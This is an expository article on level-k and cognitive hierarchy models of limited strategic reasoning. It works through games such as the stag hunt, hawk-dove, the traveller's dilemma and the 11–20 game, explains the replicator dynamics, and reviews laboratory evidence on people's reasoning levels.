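# The level-k model of limited strategic reasoning and its combination with evolutionary dynamics

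## Games, best replies and evolving populations

The level-k model describes how people who think only a few steps ahead choose in a game, meaning any situation where each person's result also depends on what the others do. It starts from a naive level-0 player, who usually picks every available action with equal probability. A level-1 player chooses the action that does best against level 0, a level-2 player chooses the one that does best against level 1, and so on. Stahl and Wilson, and separately Nagel, proposed the model in 1995 to explain laboratory data. Most people in such data look like level 1 or level 2, and very few go higher.

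This is odd if thinking further ahead is an advantage, because one would expect evolution to have removed the shallow thinkers, or experience to have taught them better. Has either process eliminated shallow thinking, or would it? If some shallow thinkers remain, do they change where the whole population's behaviour ends up? Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, explains why practice alone does not settle these questions. People who play one game many times with good feedback often learn to behave as standard theory predicts. But choosing a career or a mate allows very little practice, so skill in unfamiliar games ought to matter a good deal to how well a person does in life.

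### Payoffs, beliefs and three games

A payoff table lists what a player earns for each combination of actions. In the tables below, the rows are the player's own actions and the columns are the opponent's. Both players face the same table, so each cell shows only the row player's payoff.

The first game is the stag hunt, a coordination game. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, trace it to a story by Rousseau in which it takes two hunters to bring down a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

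| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

What a hunter should do depends on her belief, which is a probability for each action the other might take. If she thinks the other will go for the stag with probability p, then hunting stag pays 4p on average and hunting hare pays 3 for certain. Her best reply, the action with the highest expected payoff against that belief, is stag when p is above three quarters and hare when it is below. A hunter who thinks the other is tossing a coin therefore goes for the hare. (That makes both hunting hare the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, a notion that matters a great deal once mistakes enter the picture.)

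A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best reply to the others. The stag hunt has three equilibria. Both players hunt stag in one and hare in another. The third is in mixed strategies, where players randomise, and each hunts stag with probability three quarters. The definition doesn't determine which of the three will be played, which leaves room for a theory of where people start and how they adjust.

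Hawk-dove has the opposite character, since the best thing to do is the reverse of what the other does. Two animals contest a resource worth V. Hawks fight until one gets hurt, at a cost of C, and doves retreat from hawks and share with each other. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) presents, two hawks get (V − C)/2 each on average. With V = 2 and C = 6 the table is:

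| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Hawk and dove are each the best reply to the other. The only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy is mixed, with each playing hawk with probability V/C, here one third. Hawk and dove then both earn 2/3 on average.

Two payoff differences are enough to classify nearly all symmetric games with two actions. One is what the first action earns against itself minus what the second earns against the first, and the other is the same with the actions swapped. Both differences are positive in the stag hunt (1 and 3) and negative in hawk-dove (−2 and −1). If the signs differ, one action is better whatever the opponent does. This is the case in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two suspects does better by confessing, but both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

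The traveller's dilemma has many more actions, and it separates deep from shallow reasoning much more sharply. The economist Kaushik Basu devised it in 1994 and tells the story in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. An airline has damaged two identical antiques belonging to Lucy and Pete. The manager asks each of them to write down a price, in whole dollars from 2 to 100, without conferring. If the claims match, each traveller gets that amount. If they differ, both get the lower claim, plus a bonus of $2 for whoever made it and minus a penalty of $2 for the other. Claims of 46 and 100 thus pay $48 and $44. More generally the bonus and penalty are some number R greater than 1. A miniature version, with claims from 2 to 5 and R = 2, shows the structure:

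| | Other claims 2 | Other claims 3 | Other claims 4 | Other claims 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claim 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Claim 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Claim 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The columns show that the best reply to any claim above 2 is to undercut it by one. Two claims are therefore best replies to each other only when both are 2, so (2, 2) is the only Nash equilibrium of the miniature and of the full game.

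### What rationality rules out

A strategy, which may be a mixture of actions, strictly dominates an action if it pays more whatever the opponent does. If Lucy and Pete could claim only 2 or 3, then 2 would strictly dominate 3, because it earns 4 instead of 3 against a claim of 3, and 2 instead of 0 against a claim of 2. With the full range of claims, 2 no longer dominates every other claim, since the best reply to a claim of 50 is 49.

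Rationalizability is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief that gives weight only to actions the opponent could justify in the same way. Bernheim, in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984), and Pearce, in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), developed the idea at the same time, and both concluded that rational players need not reach a Nash equilibrium. In hawk-dove, for example, each animal may play hawk because it expects the other to play dove. They then fight because their beliefs were wrong, though neither reasoned badly. Both actions are also rationalizable in the stag hunt.

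In the traveller's dilemma, the same standard rules out every claim except 2. Suppose the highest claim Lucy thinks Pete might make is m. Claiming m − 1 is then better for her than claiming m. The two pay the same if Pete claims less than m − 1, because Lucy is the higher claimant either way. If Pete claims m − 1, she avoids the penalty, and if he claims m, she gets m − 1 + R, which is more than m. Claims above m do worse still. So no belief justifies a claim of 100. Pete can work this out, so Lucy should give no weight to 100, and then 99 is ruled out by the same argument. After 98 such steps, only the claim of 2 is left. A level-k player takes only the first few steps.

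Real people also tend to claim more than the equilibrium amount. Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt ran the game at the University of Virginia with claims from 80 to 200 cents, which made 80 the equilibrium claim whatever the bonus. Basu reports that the average claim was 180 when the bonus was 5 cents and 120 when it was 80 cents. With repetition, claims fell toward 80 under the large bonus but rose toward 200 under the small one, so experience does not always move people toward the equilibrium.

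Inability to do the deduction cannot be the whole explanation. Becker, Carter and Naeve had 51 members of the Game Theory Society play the original version, and 45 of them submitted a single number. Three of those chose 2, while 23 chose something from 95 to 99. These players know the argument for choosing 2, but they seem to have judged, correctly, that their colleagues would not act on it. This is a reason to interpret a low level as partly a belief about other people and only partly a limit on one's own reasoning.

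### Types that earn more grow faster

Evolutionary game theory replaces the two players with a large population whose members meet at random. Each member belongs to a type with its own way of behaving, and the state of the population is the list of the types' shares, x₁, x₂ and so on. The average payoff of type i in the current state is uᵢ, and the average over the whole population is ū.

Suppose that each individual leaves F offspring of its own type plus a number equal to its payoff, where F is the same for all. Type i's share in the next generation is then

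xᵢ(F + uᵢ) / (F + ū),

and its change from one generation to the next is

xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) / (F + ū).

If F is large, each generation moves the shares only a little and the denominator hardly varies, so it affects the speed of change and nothing else. Choosing the unit of time to absorb it leaves the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

A type's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) start from this law of motion in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*.

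Take hawk-dove with 500 hawks, 500 doves and F = 10. A hawk meets hawks and doves equally often, so it earns half of −2 plus half of 2, which is 0. A dove earns half of 0 plus half of 1, which is 0.5. The hawks leave 5,000 offspring and the doves 5,250, so the hawk share drops from 50% to about 48.8%. The equation gives the same direction: 0.5 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.125. For any hawk share h it simplifies to

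dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 3h),

which is negative above one third and positive below, so the population heads for one third hawks from any mixed start. In the stag hunt the corresponding expression for the share s of stag hunters is s(1 − s)(4s − 3). A population that starts above three quarters ends up all stag, and one that starts below ends up all hare.

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes a genetic reading of the equation, in which successful types have more offspring, and a cultural one, in which people copy those who do better. In the cultural reading, if each person occasionally looks at a randomly chosen other and, when the other earns more, switches to that person's type with a probability proportional to the gain, then people switch from type j to type i at a net rate of xᵢxⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ). Summing over all j gives xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) again.

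The match is fairly sensitive to how people imitate, though. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that if people copy anyone who earns more, however small the gain, a type grows when it beats the median payoff instead of the mean. Imitation also seems less natural for levels than for actions, because an onlooker can copy an action after seeing it once but can infer a depth of reasoning only by watching several games.

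The equation also assumes a very large population and no mutation, so a type that is absent stays absent. Models with finite populations and occasional mistakes need a different criterion, stochastic stability. A state is stochastically stable, roughly, if the population still visits it often when mistakes become very rare.

### What counts as stable

John Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if it resists invasion, meaning that once it is common, a few newcomers playing any other strategy earn less than the residents. Formally, if u(a, b) is what strategy a earns against strategy b, σ is evolutionarily stable when, for every other strategy μ, either u(σ, σ) > u(μ, σ), or the two are equal and u(σ, μ) > u(μ, μ).

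In hawk-dove, the mix that plays hawk one-third of the time is evolutionarily stable. Every strategy earns 2/3 against it, so the first comparison is a tie, but the mix does better in the second. It earns −2/3 against a hawk, where another hawk earns −2, and 4/3 against a dove, where another dove earns 1. In the stag hunt, both pure equilibria are evolutionarily stable. The mixed one is not, because it earns 3.75 against a stag hunter, while another stag hunter earns 4.

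Maynard Smith's test applies to one strategy at a time and does not describe how a population changes. For the replicator equation, the useful notion is an asymptotically stable set, which is a set of population states such that a population starting close to it stays close and eventually approaches it. The definition uses a set because different types may behave identically. In a hawk-dove population with one type of hawk and two types of dove, the hawks settle at one third, but the two kinds of dove always earn the same, so selection never favours one over the other and any split between them can persist. The set of all states with one third hawks is therefore asymptotically stable, although no single state in it is. Identical behaviour is common when the types are levels, because different levels often choose the same action.

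When the types are simply actions, evolution and rational play largely agree. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that if all actions are present at the start, the replicator equation drives out every action that repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions would remove, and that any stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. A population of travellers with fixed claims would therefore move down to claims of 2 without anybody reasoning. The population does not always settle, however. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors, the shares of the actions cycle forever.

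### Two ways to join levels to evolution

In the first kind of model, which can be called selection among levels, the types are the levels themselves. A person is born or becomes a level-1 or level-2 thinker and reasons at that level in every game. The replicator equation then changes each level's share of the population according to the levels' average payoffs. Mohlin's 2009 model works this way, so individuals cannot switch levels to suit the game, and the outcome is a distribution of thinkers across levels.

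The other kind of model holds the levels fixed and lets the actions change. People play the same game repeatedly, and the population's current or past play takes the place of the level-0 player. Mohlin (2012), in *Evolution of theories of mind*, includes a version in which a level-k player starts from the average of past play and works out k successive best replies. The outcome is a pattern of behaviour, which may or may not be an equilibrium.

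Hofbauer and Sigmund describe the simplest model related to these, in which a few people at a time revise their action and choose a best reply to the current mix. In effect, everyone is a level-1 player. Such players can adopt an action that nobody is using, which the replicator equation does not allow. In a hawk-dove population with half hawks, each reviser becomes a dove until the hawk share reaches one third, where it stays. A level-2 player in the same population expects everyone else to turn dove, and so plays hawk. If enough revisers reason this way, the hawk share may never fall to one third.

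## How the level-k model works

The level-k model needs an assumption about what level 0 does and a rule that leads from each level to the next. Write BR(b) for the best reply to a belief b. If level 0 chooses according to a distribution p, then

a₁ = BR(p), and aₖ = BR(aₖ₋₁) for every k above 1,

where aₖ is level k's action. The usual p gives every action the same probability.

In the stag hunt, level 1 hunts hare because that is the better reply to an opponent who chooses each action with equal probability. The best reply to hare is hare, so every higher level hunts hare too. In hawk-dove, the better reply to the same random opponent is dove, so level 1 plays dove, level 2 plays hawk, level 3 plays dove, and higher levels keep alternating.

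The model thus selects one of the stag hunt's three equilibria. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) use this to predict how group size affects play. In their version, a stag hunter earns 1 if the whole group hunts stag and nothing otherwise, and a hare is worth x. With two players, level 1 hunts stag if x is below a half. With three, level 1 expects the other two to choose by coin toss, so both hunt stag only a quarter of the time and x has to be below a quarter. Larger groups should therefore end up with hares more often, and in experiments they do.

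Level 0 need not describe any real player. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) treats it as a level-1 player's naive first guess about other players, and reports that the estimated share of actual level-0 players is usually zero or small.

### Ties and mistakes

The traveller's dilemma shows why the model needs a rule for ties. Suppose Pete's claim is equally likely to be any number from 2 to 100, and the bonus is $2. If Lucy raises her claim from c to c + 1, her expected payoff changes by (96 − c)/99 dollars. Her expected payoff is therefore highest at both 96 and 97, so a level-1 Lucy is indifferent between them.

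A level-2 player needs a belief about how level 1 chooses between its tied claims. Camerer and colleagues assume that indifferent players choose each tied action equally often. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, allow level 2 any belief about how the tie is broken, which can permit more actions but never fewer. In this game, both rules give the same result. Level 2 claims 95 or 96, level 3 claims 94 or 95, and claims keep falling by one per level until level 96, which can claim only 2. The possible claims of levels 1 and 2 run from 95 to 97, within the range that 23 of the 45 game theorists chose from.

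Real choices are also noisy, so applied work adds errors. A common choice is the logit rule, under which a player picks action a with probability

e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the payoff she expects from a, the sum runs over all her actions, and λ measures precision. A level-1 stag hunter, who expects 3 from the hare and 2 from the stag, hunts hare 73% of the time if λ is 1 and 95% of the time if λ is 3. Costly mistakes are thus rarer than cheap ones. In the usual level-k specification, level 2 ignores level 1's mistakes and replies to the action that level 1 intends.

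### The guessing game and the 11–20 game

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The idea goes back to Keynes, who compared investors to readers trying to win a newspaper contest by picking the faces that most other readers pick.

If the group is large, random guesses average about 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2 and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches the equilibrium guess of 0 as k increases but never reaches it.

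Level-k reasoning is easy to confuse with the elimination of bad guesses, which starts from 100 instead of 50. The average can't exceed 100, so nobody should guess more than two-thirds of that, or 66.7. If everybody knows that, nobody should guess more than 44.4, and another round lowers the limit to 29.6. The level-k model predicts an exact guess at each level, half as large as the upper limit from the corresponding round of elimination.

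With only two players, the lower guess always wins, so 0 is the best reply to a random opponent. Players at every level from 1 upwards choose it, so someone who guesses 0 could be at any of these levels.

Another difficulty with the large-group game is that any change in a player's belief about the average changes her best guess. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game without this problem. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

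The natural starting point is 20, the most that a player can get for certain. Level 1 then asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. These remain the best choices even if the player is quite unsure what the opponent will do. Suppose a player thinks that a share q of people will ask for 19. In the worst case for asking for 18, everyone else asks for 20, so 18 earns 18 + 20q on average and 19 earns 19 + 20(1 − q). Asking for 18 is still better if q is above 52.5%. By the same reasoning, asking for 17 is best if more than 55% of people ask for 18.

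Level 9 asks for 11. Nobody can ask for less, so level 10 asks for 20 and the sequence starts again. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which both players choose a single number with certainty. In its symmetric equilibrium they randomise, asking for 15 and 16 with probability 25% each, 17 with 20%, 18 with 15%, 19 with 10% and 20 with 5%. Each of these requests earns 20 on average. A request for 17, for example, earns 17 plus a 15% chance of another 20. Half of the equilibrium requests are thus for 15 or 16, which the level-k model assigns to levels 5 and 4, and those levels are rare in the laboratory.

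### The cognitive hierarchy model

A level-3 player in the level-k model is certain that everyone else is level 2, which seems a strange thing for a thoughtful person to believe. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, she expects a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2 instead, and gets their relative proportions right. If f(h) is the true share of level h in the population, a level-k player believes that the share of level h is

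gₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)) for h below k,

and zero for level k and above. She then chooses the best reply to the resulting mixture of actions.

The shares of players at each level follow a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!, where τ is the average level. Camerer and colleagues chose it because the ratio of each level's share to that of the level below is τ/k, which falls as k rises. This fits the idea that each further step of reasoning is harder. With τ = 1.5, which they found to fit many games, about 22% of players are level 0, 33% level 1, 25% level 2, 13% level 3 and 7% higher.

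A level-2 player then believes that 40% of the others are level 0 and 60% are level 1. In the guessing game she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2. The same calculation for higher levels, and for hawk-dove, gives:

| Level | Guess: level-k | Guess: cognitive hierarchy | Hawk-dove: level-k | Hawk-dove: cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | dove | dove |
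| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | hawk | hawk |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | dove | dove |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | hawk | dove |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 | dove | dove |

In hawk-dove, the two models first differ at level 4. In the level-k model, a level-4 player expects a dove and so plays hawk. In the cognitive hierarchy model, she expects 39% of lower-level players to be hawks, since half of level 0 and all of level 2 play hawk. Dove is the better reply when more than one third are hawks, so she plays dove, as does everyone above her. The whole population is then about 36% hawks, close to the equilibrium. With the same shares of levels, the level-k model gives 41%.

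Camerer and colleagues make the same criticism of level-k using a market-entry game, where firms want to enter only if few enough others do. Odd and even levels make opposite choices, so the predicted number of entrants jumps once, when demand reaches half the number of firms. In experiments, the number of entrants rises smoothly with demand. They also point out that players' beliefs become more accurate at higher levels in their cognitive hierarchy model, but less accurate in the level-k model. At τ = 1.5, a level-5 player in the level-k model believes that everybody else is level 4, though fewer than 5% of people are. In the cognitive hierarchy model, she overlooks only the 2% who are at her own level or above.

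Crawford and colleagues think this advantage matters little in practice, since levels above 3 are rare, and they find the Poisson distribution too restrictive in some applications. The models converge as τ grows, because the level just below a player's own then outnumbers all the lower levels.

Neither model allows a player to believe that others think as deeply as she does. Camerer and colleagues justify this restriction by citing people's overconfidence about their relative skill. The restriction also keeps the model from becoming circular. If level-2 players took other level-2 players into account, their choices would have to be consistent with their beliefs about one another, and the model was meant to avoid the problem of finding such choices.

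### When levels meet

Treating the levels themselves as strategies gives a new payoff table, the game between levels. For the 11–20 game it begins like this, with the row player's payoff in each cell:

| | Against level 0 | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (asks for 20) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Level 1 (asks for 19) | 39 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Level 2 (asks for 18) | 18 | 38 | 18 | 18 |
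| Level 3 (asks for 17) | 17 | 17 | 37 | 17 |

Each level from 1 to 3 assumes its opponent is exactly one level below it, and it wins the bonus only when that is true. Against any other opponent, it gives up some shekels without winning the bonus. When level 3 meets level 1, for example, level 3 gets 17 and level 1 gets 19. A level's average payoff therefore depends on the mix of levels in the population. If half the population is level 0 and half is level 1, level 1 earns 29 on average, while a level 2 player would earn 28 and a level 3 player would earn 17, less than level 0.

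A player who is right about her opponent does not always earn more than the opponent, either. In hawk-dove, a level-3 player who meets a level-2 player correctly expects a hawk, plays dove and earns 0, while the hawk earns 2. Dove was still her best choice, since fighting would have earned her −2. In the traveller's dilemma, a player can be wrong about her opponent and still earn more than the opponent does. A level-96 player claims 2 and, against a claim of 96, gets $4 while the other traveller gets nothing. But a level-2 player, who claims 95, would have received $97 against the same opponent.

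Once the sequence of best replies reaches a pure-strategy equilibrium, further levels of reasoning don't change the chosen action. If level k's action is a best reply to itself, level k + 1 chooses it too, and so does every higher level. Camerer and colleagues show that this also holds in the cognitive hierarchy model. There, level k + 1's belief is a mixture of level k's belief and level k's action. The equilibrium action is a best reply to both, so it is also a best reply to the mixture.

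The online chapter *Level-k thinking* gives an example in which moving from level 1 to level 2 raises a player's payoff, but moving higher does not. Two players each choose whether to work or shirk, and player B is better off shirking whatever A does. Player A earns 7 if both work, 9 if only B works, 1 if only A works and 0 if neither does. At level 1, A expects 4.5 from shirking and 4 from working, so she shirks and earns 0. At level 2, she predicts that B will shirk, so she works and earns 1, as she does at levels 3, 4 and 5.

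### What level 0 does

All of these predictions depend on what level 0 is assumed to do, and a different assumption can reverse them. If level 0 hunts stag more than three quarters of the time, every level hunts stag. If level 0 plays hawk less than one third of the time in hawk-dove, the odd levels play hawk and the even levels play dove. An experimenter who sees somebody play dove will then infer a different level.

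Researchers adapt their assumptions about level-0 behaviour to the game. Crawford and colleagues describe models in which level-0 players favour options with eye-catching labels and, for games where players can send messages, models in which they tell the truth and believe what they hear. These assumptions are reasonable guesses, but they may not match what people have in mind. Arad and Rubinstein cite a hide-and-seek game in which Crawford and Iriberri's assumptions about level 0 implied many level-3 and level-4 players. Penczynski later analysed the arguments players of this game gave, and found that they had no common starting point and that few took more than two steps from their own.

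The 11–20 game was partly a response to this problem. Level 1's best choice is 19 if level 0 asks for 20. It is also 19 if level 0 chooses at random, because asking for 19 then earns 21 on average, while asking for 20 earns 20. Asking for 19 remains the best choice unless level 0 picks some number below 20 much more often than 20 itself.

Suppose a researcher could pick any level 0 she liked. Would the model still rule anything out? Sometimes it does, as a game from Liu and Ziegler shows. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

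| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 3 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 3 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| Bottom | 4, 0 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |

The column player is willing to choose left only if she thinks that top and middle are equally likely and bottom is impossible. A level-2 column player expects a level-1 row player, so for her to choose left, top and middle would both have to be best replies to the same level 0. They earn the same only if left and centre are equally likely, and then each earns at most 3, while bottom earns 4. So no level 0 leads a level-2 player to choose left. Elimination never removes left, however, because top and middle are each a best reply to some belief.

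### Levels and rounds of elimination

A level-k player's action always survives k rounds of eliminating actions that are never best replies. Level 1's action is a best reply to level 0's play, so it survives the first round. Level 2's action is a best reply to an action that survived the first round, so it survives the second, and the same reasoning applies to each higher level.

The cognitive hierarchy model lacks this property. Its players always expect some opponents to be level 0, who may do things that no reasonable person would. In the guessing game with τ = 1.5, level 4 guesses 22.8, although four rounds of elimination rule out everything above 19.8. Even at higher levels, guesses never fall below about 22.3.

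A player who behaves like level 1 may have reasoned for more than one round. *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020) shows this with a game in which each player picks a number, say from 1 to 10, and wins by being exactly one below the other (or by matching, if the other picks 1). If level 1 expects a 5, the average rounded down, she picks 4. But elimination removes 10 first, then 9, then 8, and reaches 4 only in the seventh round. A player who picks 4 may therefore have expected a 5 from a naive player, or equally a 5 from somebody who expected a 6, and so on through six layers of best replies.

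Their general result concerns players whose chains of beliefs (what I think you think I think, and so on) all end at some level 0, with no other restriction. If such players are rational, and believe each other to be rational, through m layers, the actions they might choose are exactly those that survive m rounds of elimination. Level 0 makes no difference because it may lie far beyond the mth layer. In the 11–20 game, every number is a best reply to some other number, so elimination never removes anything, and choices in that game reveal nothing about how deeply people reason about each other's rationality.

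### Limited ability or low expectations

A person may behave like level 2 because she can't think any further, or because she believes that others won't. Crawford and colleagues favour the second explanation, but say the evidence is not conclusive. Arad and Rubinstein also conclude that their subjects stopped because they did not expect others to go on. Arad and Rubinstein suspect that the deeper cause is that people have trouble with sentences of the form "A thinks that B thinks that A thinks that B thinks". But they note that the calculation itself is easy, since a player only has to remember the previous answer at each step.

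In Liu (2024), *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, a level is private information, and players can reason without limit. A player with label k is sure that her opponent's label is lower, and expects an opponent with label 0 to choose at random. All players are rational and know that labels work this way. Even a player with label 0 is rational, because she values all outcomes equally. Liu proves that the choices of a player with label k settle after at most k rounds of reasoning. The player stops there because further reasoning would not change her choices. The resulting behaviour matches that of the cognitive hierarchy model in all but exceptional games.

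Liu and Ziegler extend this approach by distinguishing the player's label k from the number n of rounds she has actually reasoned. If she believes that her opponent's label is exactly k − 1, she may choose any action that survives n rounds of elimination while n is smaller than k, and only the level-k actions once n reaches k. For example, a traveller with label 5 might claim anything from 2 to 98 after two rounds of reasoning, but claims 92 or 93 after five. The precise predictions therefore come from what the player believes about her opponent, since a limit on reasoning alone produces only vague ones.

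A weaker assumption, "downward rationalizability", is that a player is sure only that her opponent's label is lower than hers. In hawk-dove, a player with label 1 must play dove. A player with label 2 may play dove if she expects label 0, or hawk if she expects label 1. Higher labels therefore allow more actions, whereas each further round of elimination allows fewer. If the researcher may also choose level 0 freely, this version rules out only actions that are never a best reply.

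According to Liu and Ziegler, experimenters can therefore interpret the levels they estimate as people's beliefs about their opponents, and need not take them as evidence of hard limits on reasoning. Choices alone may not show whether a person's reasoning is limited, since Liu's unlimited reasoners behave just like the limited ones in the original model. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) propose a test for limited ability that does not depend on a separate measure of each person's ability or sophistication.

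## What experiments show about people's levels

Experimenters have to infer a person's level from their choices, sometimes helped by what the person looks up, writes down or says they believe. First plays give the cleanest data, because people who have seen what others chose may be responding to that instead of reasoning from a naive starting point.

### First guesses

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 166 students play the guessing game in ten groups of 15 to 18. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. The winning guess was the one closest to half the average guess in three groups, two thirds of the average in four, and four thirds in the other three.

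First-round guesses averaged 27.1 when the target was half the average and 36.7 when it was two thirds. Nobody in those groups guessed 0, the equilibrium, and only 6% guessed below 10. Almost half of the guesses were close to what level 1 or level 2 would choose, with few in the gap between them, and only 6 to 10% were at level 3 or higher. The best guess, given what everyone did, was about 13.5 with a target of half and 25 with a target of two thirds, close to the level 2 guesses of 12.5 and 22.2.

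The groups whose target was four thirds of the average show where people start. Someone who starts from 100 guesses 100 at every level, because no higher guess is allowed. Someone who starts from 50 guesses 66.7 at level 1 and 88.9 at level 2. The median first guess was 66, close to the level-1 guess for someone who starts from 50.

When the target is below one, though, a level-2 player makes the same guess as somebody who eliminates bad guesses for one round and then treats the remaining ones as equally likely. With a target of two thirds, that person rules out everything above 66.7, expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2, as a level-2 player does. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2004) point this out in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, and they designed their games to tell the two apart.

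### Many games per person

A single choice reveals little about how a person reasons, so later experiments gave each person a series of different games without feedback. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, used symmetric games with three actions and allowed for levels 0, 1 and 2, equilibrium players, and "worldly" players, who best-respond to a population of the other four types. They also looked for people who take other worldly players into account, and found little sign of them. In a study of ten such games a year earlier, they had classified roughly a quarter of the subjects as level 1, half as level 2 and a quarter as equilibrium players.

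Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave 88 students 16 two-person guessing games in which the players have different limits and targets, so different ways of reasoning lead to different guesses. Suppose Anne can guess from 100 to 500 and wants to be close to 0.7 times Bob's guess, while Bob can guess from 300 to 900 and wants to be close to 1.3 times Anne's. A level-1 Anne expects Bob to average 600, the middle of his range, and guesses 420. A level-1 Bob expects 300 from Anne and guesses 390, so a level-2 Anne guesses 273. By the same steps, a level-3 Anne guesses 382, and in equilibrium she guesses 210. If she instead first rules out Bob's guesses above 650, which he should never make, she expects 475 from him and guesses 332.5.

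Subjects could choose from 200 to 800 whole numbers in each game, so exact matches are very informative. Even so, 43 of the 88 subjects came within half a point of the same type's guess in at least 7 of the 16 games. When Costa-Gomes and Crawford assigned every subject to the best-fitting type, 43 were level 1, 20 were level 2 and 3 were level 3. Another 14 played the equilibrium, 5 eliminated one round of bad guesses first, and 3 behaved as if they knew how the other subjects really guessed.

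The model's fit seems to depend on how experimenters prepare their subjects. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, ran six two-person guessing games of this kind. Only 14% of their subjects' guesses exactly matched level 1, 2, 3 or the equilibrium, against 49% in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data. Random guessing would have produced 0.7%. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's subjects had read 19 screens of instructions and had to pass a test on calculating best replies for themselves and their opponents. Georganas and colleagues gave out five printed pages and no test, and they suspect that this explains most of the difference. If so, the training may have taught some people to reason in steps of best replies.

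They also warn that the usual statistics exaggerate the number of level-1 players. A level-1 player thinks her opponent might do anything, so she expects to lose little by guessing somewhat off her best reply. The logit rule therefore predicts that her guesses will scatter widely, so level 1 also tends to be the best fit for someone who guesses with no method.

### Choices in the 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein expected the 11–20 game to bring out more steps of reasoning than other games do because its best replies are easy to find. Their subjects were 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. The last column of the table gives the average number of shekels that each request earns against the subjects' choices.

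| Request | Level | Equilibrium share | Actual share | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 14 | 6 | 0% | 6% | 14.2 |
| 13 | 7 | 0% | 3% | 14.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 12.6 |
| 11 | 9 | 0% | 4% | 11.0 |

Levels 1 to 3 account for 74% of the requests, against 45% in equilibrium. Level 3 earned the most, and level 4 would have done better than levels 1 and 2, but almost nobody chose it. Afterwards, the students were unexpectedly asked to explain their choices. Nearly all who asked for 18 or 19, and 77% of those who asked for 17, described level-k reasoning. Most of the fifth of students who asked for 16 or less said they had guessed, so their requests do not show that they reasoned through four or more steps.

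Arad and Rubinstein tried two variations to see whether people would go further. In one, asking for 20 also won the bonus if the other player asked for 11, which makes 20 more attractive. People then reasoned less deeply, with 47% of 72 students asking for 19 and only 10% for 17, presumably because they expected more people to ask for 20. In the other, every number below 20 guaranteed 17 shekels, so a further step cost nothing extra. Even so, 84% of 53 students still chose a number from 17 to 20. The price of each step is therefore not what stops people at level 3 in this game. (Risk aversion can still push requests up in the original game, so a cautious person may look shallower than she is.)

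Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, replicated the original finding of levels from 0 to 3, then tested how well the level-k model predicts behaviour in five similar games. The best predictions came from models in which players reason with some error and expect others to do the same.

### Reading levels from messages

People's choices in one of those games are hard to explain with the level-k model. The ten numbers sit in a row of boxes, and the bonus goes to whoever picks the box immediately to the left of the other player's. The "extreme" version keeps 20 at the far right but arranges the others from 19 at the far left down to 11, next to the 20. Level 1 therefore chooses 11, level 2 chooses 12, and only level 9 chooses 19. Yet people mostly chose 19 or 20.

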